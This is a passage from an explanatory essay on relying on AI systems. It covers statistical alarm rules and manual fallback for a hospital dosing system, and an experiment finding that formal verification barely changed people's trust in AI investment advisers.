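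A long good record can hide a new problem, because after a year without a bad dose the score would be so low that it would take more than 30 bad doses to raise an alarm. The hospital therefore starts a new score each month. At 200 doses a day, the hospital stops relying on the system at the third bad dose if that comes within about 13 days, at the fourth within about 26 days, or at the fifth at any time in the month. The chance of a false alarm is at most 12% a year.

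If the failure rate rose to one in 1,000, a fresh score would trigger the alarm after about three weeks and four bad doses, on average. The test would rarely catch a smaller increase. A test designed to detect a doubling of the rate, to one in 5,000, would need about 20 months of doses. Either test would count only the bad doses that staff recognise. If they miss half, a system that fails once in 5,000 doses will appear to be exactly at its limit. Specialists therefore review a random sample of doses every week, as well as every case of low blood sugar.

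After an alarm, the nurses take over. This works only if they can still do the job, so each nurse works out some doses by hand every week. The hospital looks for the cause and, if it can fix the problem, starts again at stage 1. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support the same claim, so the second attempt may take longer than the first.

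### What users make of a proof

Patients can't check any of this evidence, and an experiment on investment advice suggests that telling them about a proof may make little difference to their trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people recruited online in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to let an adviser invest any part of it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers: an AI system with no quality assurance, an AI system certified by an inspection company, an AI system with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human.

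| Adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust and investment differed among the three AI advisers by no more than chance could easily produce, and the type of assurance explained about 0.3% of the variation in each. Tausch and colleagues point to the higher median investment with the verified adviser, but a test based on ranks, which is less sensitive to extreme values, found no significant difference either. A moderate effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mean investment runs from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more with the verified adviser than with the one without assurance.

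News of the adviser's past returns had a much larger effect. The researchers told half the participants that the adviser had made 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. They also told participants that market conditions were partly responsible. Average trust still differed between the groups by 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind.

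Participants had no real money at stake and received only a short explanation of formal verification, so people choosing an adviser for their own savings might pay more attention to a proof. Participants also had some reason to ignore the proof, since showing that an adviser respects a client's attitude to risk doesn't show that it will make money. But five years of returns are poor evidence of an adviser's quality when the market can explain much of the result.

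The proof's one clear effect was on how well people felt they understood the way the adviser worked. Those with the verified adviser scored 3.30 out of 5, against 2.95 for those whose adviser had no assurance. But they had learned only that a proof existed, not how the adviser chose investments. Labels can mislead in this way. Tausch and colleagues cite a study in which a seal certifying online shops' business practices led customers to expect better products. Patients might similarly take "independently audited" to mean that an AI system is safe, when an auditor in Illinois may have checked only that its developer followed the required procedures.

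If users don't reward verified products, competition alone will give vendors little reason to pay for proofs. Demand will have to come from people who can judge the evidence, such as regulators, insurers and hospital purchasing departments. Certification can justify users' reliance only if those people are competent and honest. Users can judge that more easily when they can see a record of failures.

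The hospital therefore posts a notice on each ward rather than printing "formally verified" on its pumps. The notice gives the number of badly wrong doses in the past year, the number expected if nurses had worked out every dose, and the name of the doctor who can switch the system off. Any patient can ask for a nurse to work out the dose instead.
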